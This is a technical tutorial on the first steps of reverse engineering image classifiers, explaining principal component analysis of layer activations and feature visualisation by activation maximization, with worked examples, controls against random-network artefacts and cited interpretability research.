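# Principal component analysis and feature visualisation as first steps in reverse engineering a vision model

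## The task and the terms it needs

Reverse engineering a vision model means examining the inside of a trained network to work out how it turns an image into an answer. The network performs a long sequence of arithmetic operations on pixel values. Its builders choose the operations, and training on many example images adjusts the numbers used in them until most of the outputs are correct. Nobody writes down the procedure that the trained network follows. Anyone with a copy of the network can read every number in it, but can learn very little about that procedure from the numbers alone.

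A good account describes which properties of an image the network computes, where it computes them, and how they lead to the output. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, give one for a fragment of InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers trained on photographs. In a layer somewhat past the middle, one unit responds to cars. It takes input from earlier units that respond to parts of cars, and its connections are arranged so that windows high in its field of view and wheels low in it raise its output. The network therefore computes the property "car" in that layer by combining simpler properties according to their positions. Olah's team had by then spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons, and wrote that they had only begun to understand a single vision model.

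Researchers call this kind of work mechanistic interpretability, but they differ on how much understanding it should aim for. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, gives the aim as a complete specification of the network's computation. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues ask only for enough knowledge of the mechanism to predict what the network will do, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some practical goal. Comparing inputs with outputs often doesn't provide even that much. For example, Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. On ordinary fishing photographs, such a model can score as well as one that uses the fish.

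A vision model's weights, the numbers that training adjusted, are hard to interpret directly. *Visualizing Weights* (2021) compares the problem to reverse engineering a large compiled program, with the weights as the assembly instructions. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah illustrates it with a page of code in which the meaning of every variable is still unknown, so that any of them might stand for a line, a dog or a wheel. A weight connects two units, so it can't be interpreted without knowing what both units respond to. Olah therefore splits the job into understanding the units and then understanding the weights between them. Principal component analysis and feature visualisation both belong to the first step, understanding the units.

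### From pixels to logits

The teaching example in *Convolutional Layers and Convolutional Networks* is a network for handwritten digits that is small enough to follow step by step. It takes in a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, the format of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The first layer is convolutional, which means it slides a grid of 5 by 5 weights over the image. At each position, it multiplies each of the 25 pixels under the grid by the corresponding weight, then adds up the results, plus a constant. This gives a map of 24 by 24 numbers, which are high wherever the image matches the pattern in the grid. The layer has six such grids, so it produces six maps, or channels. A ReLU then replaces every negative number with zero, and pooling keeps only the largest number in each 2 by 2 block, which leaves six maps of 12 by 12.

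A second convolutional layer does the same to these maps. Each of its sixteen channels combines all six earlier maps, so it can respond to an arrangement of simple patterns, such as a stroke that meets another at a corner. After pooling there are sixteen maps of 4 by 4, or 256 numbers, which the network flattens into one list. The remaining layers are fully connected, meaning that each number in a layer is a weighted sum of all the numbers in the previous layer, plus a constant, followed by a ReLU. The first two of these layers have 60 and 40 neurons. The last has no ReLU and gives ten outputs, called *logits*, one per digit. The network's answer is the digit with the highest logit. In total, the network has 20,842 adjustable numbers.

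In 2023, the interpretability researchers Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn reverse engineered a digit network with the same design. *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*, which Heimersheim posted under the forum name StefanHex (2023), lists the network's layers: two convolutional blocks, a fully connected layer that turns 400 numbers into 200, and a final layer that turns those 200 into two logits. The network has two logits because it sorts the images by a hidden yes-or-no rule, not by digit. Its 200-neuron layer is a convenient example for defining terms.

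A *unit* is one neuron in a fully connected layer, or one channel in a convolutional layer. Its *activation* is the number it outputs for a given image. A channel outputs a whole map, so when one number is needed, it is usually the average or maximum over the map. The *embedding* of an image in a layer is the list of all that layer's activations for the image. In the 200-neuron layer, the embedding has 200 entries and can be treated as a point in a space with 200 axes, one per unit. Sixty thousand images make a cloud of sixty thousand points. Other writers use "representation" or "activation space" for this space or the points in it.

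A *direction* is a weighted combination of units, written as a vector *d* in the embedding space. The dot product *d · h*, which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products, measures how far an embedding *h* lies along *d*. It is a distance in the ordinary sense if *d* has length one. A single unit is also a direction, with weight one on itself and zero elsewhere. Directions matter because a network can store a property in a mixture of units, which no single unit would reveal.

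One direction in the 200-neuron layer comes straight from the weights. Write *w₁* and *w₀* for the lists of 200 weights that produce the logits of class 1 and class 0, and *b₁* and *b₀* for the constants. The *logit difference* is then

*z₁ − z₀ = (w₁ − w₀) · h + (b₁ − b₀)*

If the class 1 output minus the class 0 output is positive, the network answers class 1. The usual conversion to a probability also depends only on this difference. A difference of 0 gives even odds, and a difference of 2 gives class 1 a probability of about 88 per cent. The constants shift the difference by the same amount for every image, so any variation in it between images lies along *w₁ − w₀*.

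If a made-up layer of three units has activations (2, 0, 1) and *w₁ − w₀* is (1.0, −0.5, 0.6), the logit difference, leaving aside the constants, is 2.0 + 0 + 0.6 = 2.6. The first unit contributes most of this. The second contributes nothing for this image, but it would push towards class 0 on an image that activated it. The logit difference can be split into one term per unit like this only in the layer just before the logits. In earlier layers, a unit's influence passes through more weights and at least one ReLU, and its share of the output can depend on the other units' activations.

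### Two inexpensive tools

Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the embeddings spread most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. Plotting each image by its position along the top two directions gives a two-dimensional view of a space with hundreds of dimensions. The method requires one pass of the dataset through the network, to record the embeddings, and one matrix decomposition. For 60,000 images and 200 units, the matrix holds 12 million numbers, which an ordinary laptop can handle. The notebook that reproduces all of Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's results, including the interventions, needs about 13 GB of memory and no graphics processor. Principal component analysis is a good first step in studying a network nobody understands yet because it needs no labels or description of what to look for, but it also doesn't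 take the network's output into account.

Feature visualisation works on one unit or direction at a time. It starts from an image of random noise and keeps the network's weights fixed. At each step it calculates the gradient, which is how a small change to each pixel would alter the chosen activation, and shifts the pixels in the direction that raises that activation. After enough steps, the noise becomes a picture of something the unit responds to strongly. A few hundred steps per unit is a reasonable figure, but the range is wide. *CNN feature visualization in 50 lines of code* shows a recognisable pattern after ten steps, while Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, ran 2,560 steps for each of their much more polished images. At 300 steps each, all 200 units of the digit network need 60,000 gradient steps, or about as much computation as one round of training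 on the MNIST images. A large network has many more units and each step takes more computation, so one has to choose which units to visualise.

### Observing and intervening

Observing a network means running images through it and recording activations. Intervening means overwriting some activations partway through a run, letting the later layers continue from the altered values, and seeing how the output changes. Observation can reveal a pattern nobody had thought to look for, but it doesn't show whether the network uses that pattern.

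Suppose units A and B are both active on every image that contains a vertical stroke and inactive on all others. Their activations rise and fall together, so principal component analysis gives them similar weight. Feature visualisation may well produce an image of a stroke for each. But suppose the later layers use A's activation and not B's. Overwriting A's activation on an image with a stroke then changes the logit difference, while overwriting B's has no effect. If the units were in the layer just before the logits, one could see this from the weights. In earlier layers, a unit's influence spreads over many paths, so intervening is usually the practical way to find out.

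Principal component analysis is purely observational. Feature visualisation is harder to classify. Olah and colleagues credit it with establishing a causal link, arguing that everything in the finished image is there because it made the unit fire more. They are right, and searching a dataset for images that activate the unit doesn't establish such a link. But the link is only from the image to the unit, so even a convincing picture of a stroke is no evidence of how the unit affects the output. Sharkey and colleagues likewise distinguish what causes a component to activate from what happens downstream once it has, and recommend describing both.

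*Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* combines observation with experiment to study face recognition in an image network. It first identifies units that respond much more to faces than to other images, then silences them and measures the damage to recognition. Stronger responses went with greater damage, with a correlation of −0.61 between response strength and the effect of silencing. Silencing face-selective units in only the first five of the layers studied also sharply reduced the sixth layer's response to faces compared with its response to other categories. Selectivity was therefore a useful guide to function, but it could not replace the experiment, because a correlation of that size accounts for a little over a third of the variation.

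Sharkey and colleagues conclude that a description of what a unit does should count as a hypothesis until someone tests it, and add that researchers have often skipped the test. Intervening is the most direct test, but researchers can also check whether the hypothesis correctly predicts the unit's activation on new images or which inputs the network will get wrong.

### The claim, and the order of work

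Heimersheim and Hobbhahn wrote that the most useful tools for understanding their network were principal component analysis of the embeddings and feature visualisation, while interventions clarified their understanding and corrected slight misconceptions. Stephen Casper of MIT had trained the network as a public challenge and kept its labelling rule secret. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, he called the solution thorough and found its most compelling evidence in an intervention, a clean application of causal scrubbing. The two verdicts are compatible if "useful" means useful for arriving at the idea and "compelling" means good grounds for believing it. Casper described the task as completely toy, and a layer of 200 units behind a two-way choice is a very favourable setting. It remains open whether tools that take so little effort produce equally good ideas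 in larger networks, and how often an idea that looks right at this stage turns out to be wrong.

The order of work below suits a small network, and also a single layer of a large one.

1. Choose a layer. The one just before the logits is the easiest start, because there the output is a plain weighted sum of the units. Earlier layers tend to hold simpler properties, and it takes more effort to connect them to the answer.
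2. Plot it. Compute the principal components, draw every image as a point, and colour the points by the network's own answers. The true labels are the wrong choice of colour even when they are available, since the thing to be explained is the network, mistakes included. Clusters, lines and bends in the cloud are all worth following up, and so are the units that weigh most in the directions along which the colours separate.
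3. Visualise those units. Put the real images that activate each one most strongly beside its generated image. Olah and colleagues regard the pair as quite a strong argument already, because the real images show how the unit behaves in practice and can expose a second, unrelated thing that it responds to.
4. State a hypothesis that could turn out false. "These units have something to do with strokes" is too loose. "These twelve units respond to a vertical stroke and raise the logit difference, and on images without a stroke they make no difference" commits its author to results on both kinds of image.
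5. Test it by overwriting activations. The simplest version is ablation, which removes what a unit contributes by giving it a fixed or unrelated value; causal scrubbing, much stricter, swaps every activation that the hypothesis says one may swap. If the predicted change fails to appear, either the description is wrong or the units were the wrong pieces to describe, and the work goes back to the pictures or to the plot.

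## Computing and reading the principal components of a layer

### The calculation

To plot a layer, one runs *n* images through the network and records the embedding of each. If the layer has *d* units, this gives a matrix *H* with one row per image and one column per unit.

The next step is to average each column, which gives the mean embedding *μ*, and to subtract it from every row:

*xᵢ = hᵢ − μ*

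Without this step, the first direction would mostly point from the origin to the mean activation, especially after a ReLU, where no activation is negative. It would then reflect the layer's average activity and capture little of how the images differ.

The centred rows form a matrix *X*, and the covariance matrix is

*C = XᵀX / n*

The covariance matrix has *d* rows and *d* columns, and its diagonal holds the variance of each unit. The entry for two different units is their covariance, which is positive if they tend to rise together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low.

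The principal components are the eigenvectors of *C*, which are the vectors of length one that satisfy

*C a = λ a*

Multiplying by *C* changes the direction of most vectors, but it only scales an eigenvector *a*, by a factor *λ* called the eigenvalue, so *Ca* = *λa*. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, derive this equation by looking for the direction of greatest spread. The variance of the images' positions along a direction *a* of length one is *aᵀCa*. Maximising this variance leads to the eigenvector equation, and the variance along each eigenvector equals its eigenvalue. The eigenvectors, ranked from largest eigenvalue to smallest, are therefore the successive directions of greatest spread.

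The *d* entries of an eigenvector *aₖ* are its loadings, one per unit. The score of image *i* on component *k* is

*sᵢₖ = (hᵢ − μ) · aₖ*

and the explained variance of the component is

*λₖ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d)*

The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the units' variances, so the components' shares of the total variance add up to one. If *a* solves the equation, so does *−a*. The signs are therefore arbitrary, and two programs can return mirror-image plots of the same layer and both be right. Jolliffe and Cadima reserve "principal component" for the list of scores, while interpretability researchers usually use it to mean the direction.

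Much software skips *C* and computes the singular value decomposition of the centred matrix, *X = U L Aᵀ*. The columns of *A* are then the loadings, *UL* holds the scores, and the squared singular values divided by *n* are the variances. *It's a long way to the top (if you wanna biplot)* shows both methods, which give the same loadings except for sign. If *H* is too large to store, one can build up *C* batch by batch and discard the activations, as *Spectral Analysis of Latent Representations* (2019) does. This only requires running sums of *h* and *hhᵀ*, because *C* equals the average of *hhᵀ* minus *μμᵀ*. For 200 units, the sums contain about 40,000 numbers, however many images there are.

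### Six images and two units

A layer with two units is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose it gives the activations below for six images, and the logit difference is *h₁ + h₂ − 1*. The difference is −1 for the first two images, so the network puts them in class 0. It is 1 or 3 for the other four, so the network puts them in class 1.

| Image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Network's class | Score on component 1 | Score on component 2 |
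|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2.83 | 1.41 |
| D | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 4 | 1 | −2.83 | 1.41 |
| F | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1.41 | 0 |

The mean embedding is (1, 1). Subtracting it leaves (−1, −1), (−1, −1), (3, −1), (1, −1), (−1, 3) and (−1, 1). The squares of the first coordinates add up to 14, so the variance of unit 1 is 14/6, or 7/3, and unit 2 has the same variance. The products of the two coordinates add up to 1 + 1 − 3 − 1 − 3 − 1 = −6, so the covariance is −6/6, or −1. The covariance matrix has rows (7/3, −1) and (−1, 7/3).

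Multiplying this matrix by (1, −1) gives (10/3, −10/3), which is the same vector stretched by 10/3. Multiplying it by (1, 1) gives (4/3, 4/3), a stretch of 4/3. Scaled to length one, the components are (1, −1)/√2 and (1, 1)/√2. The eigenvalues, 10/3 and 4/3, add up to 14/3, so the first component accounts for 71.4 per cent of the variance and the second for 28.6 per cent. Jolliffe and Cadima divide by *n* − 1 instead of *n*, which would change 7/3 to 2.8 and −1 to −1.2 but leave the directions and percentages the same.

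Image C has the centred embedding (3, −1), so its score is (3 + 1)/√2 = 2.83 on the first component and (3 − 1)/√2 = 1.41 on the second. With the first component plotted horizontally and the second vertically, the six images form a V, with A and B at the corner, C and D on the right arm, and E and F on the left arm. The digit classifier's 200-neuron layer also produces a V.

The class 0 images score 0 on the first component, with class 1 images on both sides, so no single cut along it separates the classes. A cut at −0.7 on the second component separates them perfectly. The first component, which has the larger variance, shows which unit is active. The second shows the total activity, and the logit difference depends only on that total.

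### Choices that change the result

The number of components needed depends mostly on the layer. In *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis*, Harley, Stinis and colleagues (2023) studied a ResNet-18, a convolutional network of eight blocks that classifies small photographs into ten classes. They projected the activations of each block onto its leading components and trained simple classifiers on the scores. In the last three blocks, two or three components were enough to reach 90 per cent of the network's accuracy. In the early blocks, a linear classifier kept improving as they added components, up to the full size of the layer. A two-dimensional plot of an early layer therefore leaves out much of the information useful for classification.

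Late layers have the opposite problem. Harley and colleagues attribute their result to neural collapse, in which the activations for all images of a class are close to the class average. A plot of such a layer shows ten tight clusters, which reflect the network's classifications but give few clues to how it computed them. If the clusters just before the logits show no structure within each class, it makes sense to examine an earlier layer. Harley and colleagues recommend the layers before the collapse for studying misclassified images.

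The variance depends on the inputs, so changing the mix of images can change the percentages even if the network stays the same. Dropping images A and B from the six lowers the second component's share from 28.6 to 9.1 per cent, while including 96 such images instead of two raises it to 49.1 per cent. A representative sample is a good default because it shows what varies in ordinary use. A sample from a single class shows variation that differences between classes would otherwise obscure.

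To compare two kinds of image, one should fit the components to both together, then plot each kind separately on the same axes. Cybiński, Płodzień and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing out-of-distribution generalization of neural networks*, did this with networks that classify the phases of a physical system. They trained the networks on data without disorder, then looked at where disordered data fell. In a network that generalised well to disordered data, mildly disordered data fell in the same two clusters as the clean data, while in one that generalised badly, disordered data formed separate clusters.

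The sample should also contain many more images than the layer has units. With *n* images, at most *n* − 1 components have any variance, so a small sample can make the layer's variance look concentrated in fewer components than it is. A few extreme images can also dominate a whole component. Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, computed 50 components for a collection of newspaper articles and discarded twelve because a handful of articles dominated them. A quick check is to look at the images with the largest scores and then repeat the analysis without them.

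One can record activations before or after the nonlinearity. The values after the ReLU are usually the better choice, because the next layer receives them and the formula for the logit difference applies to them. The values before the ReLU show how far each image was from activating a unit, which may help explain why the unit stayed at zero, but they also include variation that no later layer can use. For example, if images A and B had values of (−5, −1) and (−1, −2) before the ReLU, they would be far apart in a plot of those values but identical in a plot of the values after the ReLU.

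*Convolutional layers* need a further decision, since each channel produces a map. The second convolutional layer in the small digit network of the teaching example has sixteen channels with maps of 4 by 4. There are three ways to turn its output into rows of *H*:

- Flattening the maps gives one row of 256 numbers per image. This keeps everything, but the same stroke in two places gives two quite different embeddings.
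- Pooling each map to its average or maximum gives one row of 16 numbers per image. This keeps what the image contains and drops where it is. The average favours patterns that recur across the image, while the maximum also registers a pattern that occurs once. Cybiński and colleagues used the average, and in their networks it was the obvious choice because the final layer itself receives averages.
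- Treating every position as a data point gives 16 rows of 16 numbers per image. The components then describe local patterns, and one can draw their scores back onto the image as a map, which is useful in large vision models.

*Scaling* means dividing each unit's centred activations by their standard deviation, so that every unit has variance one. The components then come from the correlation matrix instead of the covariance matrix. Jolliffe and Cadima recommend this when the variables have different units of measurement, since otherwise changing centimetres to millimetres would change the components. Activations have no units of measurement, and large activations often have large effects, so there seems to be a case for leaving them unscaled.

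But the scale of a unit in a ReLU network is partly arbitrary. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and constant by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Doing this to unit 2 in the example would raise the first component's share from 71.4 to 99.2 per cent and make that component consist almost entirely of unit 2. Scaled units avoid this problem, but scaling magnifies units that rarely activate. A unit that outputs 1 on six images out of 60,000 and 0 on the rest has a standard deviation of about 0.01, so scaling puts those six images about 100 standard deviations out. Units that never activate have to be removed before scaling, since their standard deviation is zero. A sensible routine is to start with unscaled units, repeat the plot with scaled ones, and be suspicious of any structure that appears in only one of the plots.

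The last choice is how many components to keep. A plot can show two, or three if colour represents the third. For other purposes, people often keep enough to explain a fixed share of the variance. Jolliffe and Cadima give 70 per cent as a common cut-off and call it subjective. Harley and colleagues doubt that such thresholds suit neural networks, because in the second half of their network the components needed for 90 per cent of the accuracy explained only 20 to 40 per cent of the variance.

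Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, measure the effect on the network's output instead. They keep the first *k* scores, set the others to zero, and convert the result back into activations:

*h′ = μ + s₁a₁ + … + sₖaₖ*

They then run the rest of the network on *h′* and measure how much worse its predictions become. In their networks, which predict properties of atomic nuclei, a fairly small number of components preserved most of the performance. *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports a similar test on three image classifiers. Keeping 95 per cent of the variance took 14 to 16 components out of 512, and accuracy changed by at most 0.06 percentage points. The paper concludes that most dimensions are noise, but this result doesn't fully support that conclusion, because overall accuracy can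 stay the same when some answers become correct and others become wrong. Harley and colleagues also found that the low-variance components of intermediate layers held information that helped a linear classifier.

If we reconstruct the embeddings of the six images from only the first component, A becomes (1, 1) and C becomes (3, −1). The coordinates of each reconstructed embedding add up to 2, so every logit difference is 1 and the network puts every image in class 1. With only the second component, the network gives its original answer for all six images. Variance can be a poor guide to importance, so it's worth running this check on single components as well as on the first *k*.

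### Reading the plot

Colouring the points by logit difference works better than colouring them by the network's class alone. A scale centred on zero shows both the boundary between the classes and how strongly the network favours its answer on either side. More than two classes require a different number, such as the margin used in *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022), which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the others. The paper uses the margin rather than just whether the answer is correct because the margin preserves information about the network's confidence. Replacing the correct class with the one the network chose gives a version that needs no labels.

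Next, one can draw the logit-difference direction into the plot. In the layer just before the logits, this direction is *w = w₁ − w₀*, and its arrow has the coordinates (*w · a₁*, *w · a₂*). In the example *w* is (1, 1), so the arrow is (0, 1.41) and points straight up, away from the corner of the V. With hundreds of units most of *w* may lie outside the plane of the plot, and the arrow alone doesn't reveal that. Because scores on different components are uncorrelated, the variance of the logit difference splits neatly into one term per component:

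*var(z₁ − z₀) = λ₁(w · a₁)² + λ₂(w · a₂)² + … + λ_d(w · a_d)²*

Dividing the sum of the first two terms by the total gives the share of the output's variance that the plot can account for. In the example, the first term is zero and the second is 8/3, which is the whole variance. If the share is low in a real layer, the components with the largest terms would make a more informative plot.

In earlier layers the output is not a weighted sum of the units, so there is no single arrow to draw. Kitouni and colleagues instead lay a grid of points over the plane of the plot, convert each point back into activations with the other components at their mean, and run the rest of the network on those activations. The outputs colour the background behind the data. Just before the logits this background has straight bands at right angles to the arrow, while in earlier layers the boundaries can bend. The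 background is trustworthy only near actual data points, because some of the grid corresponds to activations that no image could produce, such as the (3, −1) above, which is impossible after a ReLU.

Components are always at right angles and in order of variance, but the structure in the data need not follow them. If the plot has visible arms, one should find each arm's direction separately by fitting a straight line to its images. This gives a direction (*b₁*, *b₂*) in the plot, which *b₁a₁ + b₂a₂* converts into weights on units. In the example, where the components mix two units, the right arm rises by one for each step across, so its direction is (1, 1)/√2, which converts to (1, 0), or unit 1 alone. The left arm converts to (0, 1), or unit 2 alone.

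Psychologists faced this problem in the 1940s. Rohe and Zeng describe how L. L. Thurstone looked for "radial streaks" in plots of test scores. He considered an interpretation safe if most points lay along the streaks or near the origin, with few in between. Varimax, a popular automatic method, rotates the leading components together until each has many scores close to zero and a few large ones. When Rohe and Zeng applied it to eight components from 300,000 *New York Times* articles, the streaks lined up with the axes. If the points form a round, normally distributed cloud, there are no preferred axes to find, because every rotation fits equally well.

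Rohe and Zeng's theory partly fits layers with a ReLU. It requires the underlying factors to have heavier tails than a normal distribution, and any variable that is exactly zero for more than five sixths of the inputs meets that condition. But it also requires the factors to be independent, and two arms are not independent if activity on one rules out activity on the other. Varimax is also limited to axes at right angles, and Jolliffe and Cadima warn that including one more component in the rotation can change the results considerably. For a plot with two clear arms, fitting two lines is simpler and probably better.

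A bend can also appear when the data vary smoothly along a continuum instead of forming two arms, as with digits that differ gradually in slant. Kitouni and colleagues warn of phantom oscillations, wave patterns that principal component analysis can produce from data without any waves. Both noise and smooth variation can cause them. Each component then has its own frequency, and the highest-ranked components have the lowest frequencies. If the first component follows half a wave along the continuum and the second follows a full wave, plotting one against the other gives a parabola, which is easy to mistake for a V. To tell them apart, one can plot the activations of individual units in order along the bend. Units tend to switch on and off in sequence along a continuum, whereas two arms have a different group of units active on each side.

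This requires a list of the units that matter most, which the loadings provide. The squared loadings of a component add up to one, so in a layer of 200 units an even spread would give each unit a loading of about 0.07 in absolute value. Units with loadings well above that size are worth listing with their signs on both components. In the example, unit 1 has the signs (+, +) and unit 2 has (−, +), which places them on the right and left arms respectively.

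The signs of a component's loadings can suggest what it measures. Jolliffe and Cadima analyse nine measurements of 88 fossil teeth. All the loadings on the first component have the same sign, so it measures overall size. On the second, the three measurements of length have one sign and the six of height and width have the other, so it measures shape. The meaning of those variables was already known, but units in a network have no such labels, so the next step after listing the units is feature visualisation.

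One can also draw the units in the plot as arrows. Arrows with the raw loadings as coordinates show the units as directions in the embedding space, so in the example they lie exactly along the arms. These arrows are the right choice for comparing units with the arms or with the logit-difference direction. A standard biplot multiplies each coordinate by √*λₖ*, so that the cosine of the angle between two arrows approximates the correlation between the units. In the example, the cosine equals the correlation exactly, at −3/7, because the two components account for all the variance.

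Finally, one can place chosen or invented images on the plot. Each new image goes through the network, and its scores are computed with the existing *μ* and loadings. A good candidate is an ordinary image with a single change, such as a digit with a thicker stroke or with black and white reversed. If position along an arm measures some property, changing that property should move the image along the arm. Invented images can also land where no real image does. For example, one that gave the activations (3, 3) would have the scores 0 and 2.83, which would put it directly above the corner and between the arms. That would show that the network can activate both units at once, and that the gap between the arms reflects which images are in the dataset. An image's position on the plot means little if most of *h − μ* lies outside the plane. To check this, one can subtract the squared scores on the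 two components from the squared length of *h − μ*, which gives the squared distance from the plane.

### Two controls

Clear structure in a plot may not come from training. It could already be in the images, or the architecture could produce it with any weights. Two controls that take little compute help distinguish these cases.

One check is to run the same analysis on the raw pixels. For MNIST, *H* then has 784 columns, one per pixel, and the colours should still come from the trained network's output. If the same arms or clusters appear with the same colours, the layer's plot is no evidence that the network computed them. When Cybiński and colleagues applied UMAP, a nonlinear alternative to principal component analysis, to their raw inputs, it separated the two phases better than most of their trained networks did. Even if the plots match, the network may well pass the structure through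 and use it.

The other control is to run the same images through an untrained copy of the network, which has the same architecture but random weights, then record the same layer and again colour the points by the trained network's output. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) calls comparison with such a network a key sanity check, and notes that random weights can preserve or even amplify sparse structure in the inputs. Some summary numbers fail this control. Harley and colleagues cite earlier work in which the number of components needed for 90 per cent of the variance followed much the same pattern from layer to layer in trained and untrained networks. A small number of large components is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned anything. *Visualizing probabilistic models* (2018) used a variant of principal component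 analysis to follow an MNIST network through training. At the start, when the network got about 90 per cent of the images wrong, the digits formed a cloud.

The comparison matters more as the number of components examined grows. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-imaging study that found apparent signs of social emotion in a dead fish. It passes 300 film-review sentences through a language model with random weights, then tests each layer's principal components for correlation with whether the review was positive. Several were significant at the 5 per cent level, even though the model had learned nothing. At that level, about five in 100 meaningless components will appear significant by chance. Dividing the threshold by the number of components tested removes most of these false positives.

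That correction doesn't help when an effect is much larger than chance but no larger than in a random network, so it's better to measure the same thing in the trained network and in several random copies. One such measure is how many images a single cut along the best component classifies correctly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests milder controls, including networks with only one block of weights randomised and checkpoints saved partway through training. Comparing checkpoints can show when the arms appeared and whether this happened as the network's accuracy rose.

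## Generating images that strongly activate a unit

A component's loadings show which units are worth examining, but not what those units respond to. Neuroscientists had the same difficulty with real neurons. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) describes a 1950s experiment in which David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed a cat many images while recording from a cell in its visual cortex, and found that the cell fired strongly for edges at a particular angle. Hubel and Wiesel had to try images one at a time, whereas in an artificial network the gradient shows how to change every pixel at once to increase a unit's activation.

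### The procedure

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced this method as "activation maximization". For a unit with activation *a(x)* on an image *x*, they looked for the image with the highest activation among all images of a given norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. Some limit of this kind is necessary, because otherwise multiplying every pixel by ten could raise the activation without changing the pattern. The procedure has five steps:

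1. Fill an image with random values.
2. Run it through the network and calculate the gradient *∂a/∂x*, which has one entry per pixel.
3. Add a small multiple of the gradient to the image: *x ← x + ε ∂a/∂x*.
4. Bring the image back within its limits. Erhan and colleagues rescaled it to the average norm of the dataset, while clipping each pixel to the range from 0 to 1 is a common alternative.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the activation stops rising, or for a fixed number of steps.

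Erhan and colleagues tried this on networks trained without labels on distorted MNIST digits and on 12-by-12-pixel patches of photographs. They started from nine random images per unit, and most of these led to roughly the same pattern, with similar final activations. When they fed the patterns back into the network, each one mostly activated its own unit. With 20-by-20-pixel patches, however, different starting images led to different results. They suspected that the method had worked on the other images only because those were so simple.

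On networks for full-size photographs, the basic procedure produces mostly noise, and much of the later research aimed to suppress it. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) added several constraints that made the images easier to recognise. A year later, *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* restricted the search to images that a second network could generate. In 2017, *Feature Visualization* produced clear images without a second network by changing how the optimisation represents the image and by randomly shifting, rotating and scaling it at every step.

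### A unit simple enough to solve by hand

The effect of the procedure can be worked out exactly for a unit with no layers before it. Suppose the unit outputs *w · x + b*, a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, and pixels range from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The gradient is then *w* for every image. Each step brightens the pixels with positive weights and darkens those with negative weights, until they reach 1 or 0. No other image activates the unit more strongly, because each pixel adds to the sum separately. The constant has no effect on the image, and a pixel with a weight of zero keeps its random starting value.

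Let *c* be a black-and-white template and set the weights to *w = c − ½*. The weight is ½ where the template is white and −½ where it is black, so the image that activates the unit most strongly is *c*. For a unit with weights −*w*, it is the inverse of *c*.

For example, let *c* be a 3 by 3 black image with a white middle column. Ignoring the constant, the unit's value is 3 × ½ = 1.5 for the template, 0 for an all-black image, −1.5 for an all-white image, and −3 for the inverse of the template. For any black-and-white image, the value is 1.5 minus ½ for each pixel that differs from the template. The unit therefore measures how closely an image matches *c*, and the optimised image shows this because it is *c* itself.

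The picture is so informative here because all the weights have the same size. With clipping, a pixel turns white whether its weight is 0.01 or 5, so the image shows only the signs of the weights. Erhan and colleagues point out that if the norm is fixed instead, the best image is proportional to *w*, so pixels with larger weights stand out more. The best image for a unit can therefore depend on which constraint is used.

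In a deep network, the weights of this sum depend on the image, because each image activates some of the earlier units and leaves others at zero. As long as the same units stay active and the same positions hold the maximum in each pooling block, the activation is a fixed weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. When the image changes enough to alter which units are active or which positions hold the maximum, the weights change. The first gradient therefore gives a template valid only for images close to the starting noise, and each later step may follow a slightly different template.

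If the optimisation converges with clipped pixels, no white pixel in the finished image has a negative gradient and no black pixel has a positive one, as in the simple unit. But this only describes the network near that image. The unit may respond just as strongly, through other earlier units, to a different pattern that the image doesn't show.

A ReLU can also prevent the optimisation from starting. Suppose the 3 by 3 unit has a constant of −1 and a ReLU, and the starting image is grey, with every pixel at ½. The weighted sum is −0.75, so the value before the ReLU is −1.75 and the output is 0. Small changes to the pixels leave the output at 0, so the gradient is zero and the image never changes, even though the template would produce an output of 0.5.

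If the ReLU outputs zero for the initial noise, its gradient is zero and optimisation stalls, leaving a finished image identical to the noise. The simplest solution is to maximise the value before the ReLU. Erhan and colleagues did the equivalent by defining the activation as the sum of a unit's inputs plus its constant. Even this gradient is zero if every path from the pixels to the unit runs through inactive earlier units. One then needs a different starting image, such as a real one that activates the unit. Optimisation is less likely to stall for a channel, because its whole map would have to be zero.

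### Choosing what to maximise

Any number the network computes can replace *a(x)*. The usual choices are below, where *h* is a layer's embedding and *z* is the logits.

| Objective | Quantity to maximise | What the image shows |
|---|---|---|
| Single neuron | One unit's activation, or one position in a channel's map | A pattern; for a convolutional layer, in one place only |
| Channel | Sum of the channel's map | The pattern repeated across the image |
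| Whole layer | Sum of all squared activations | Anything that strongly activates the layer (the "DeepDream" images) |
| Direction | *d · h* | What a combination of units responds to |
| Class logit | *zₖ* | Evidence for class *k* |
| Class probability | *pₖ* | Evidence for class *k*, or the absence of evidence for other classes |
| Logit difference | *z₁ − z₀* | What favours class 1 over class 0 |

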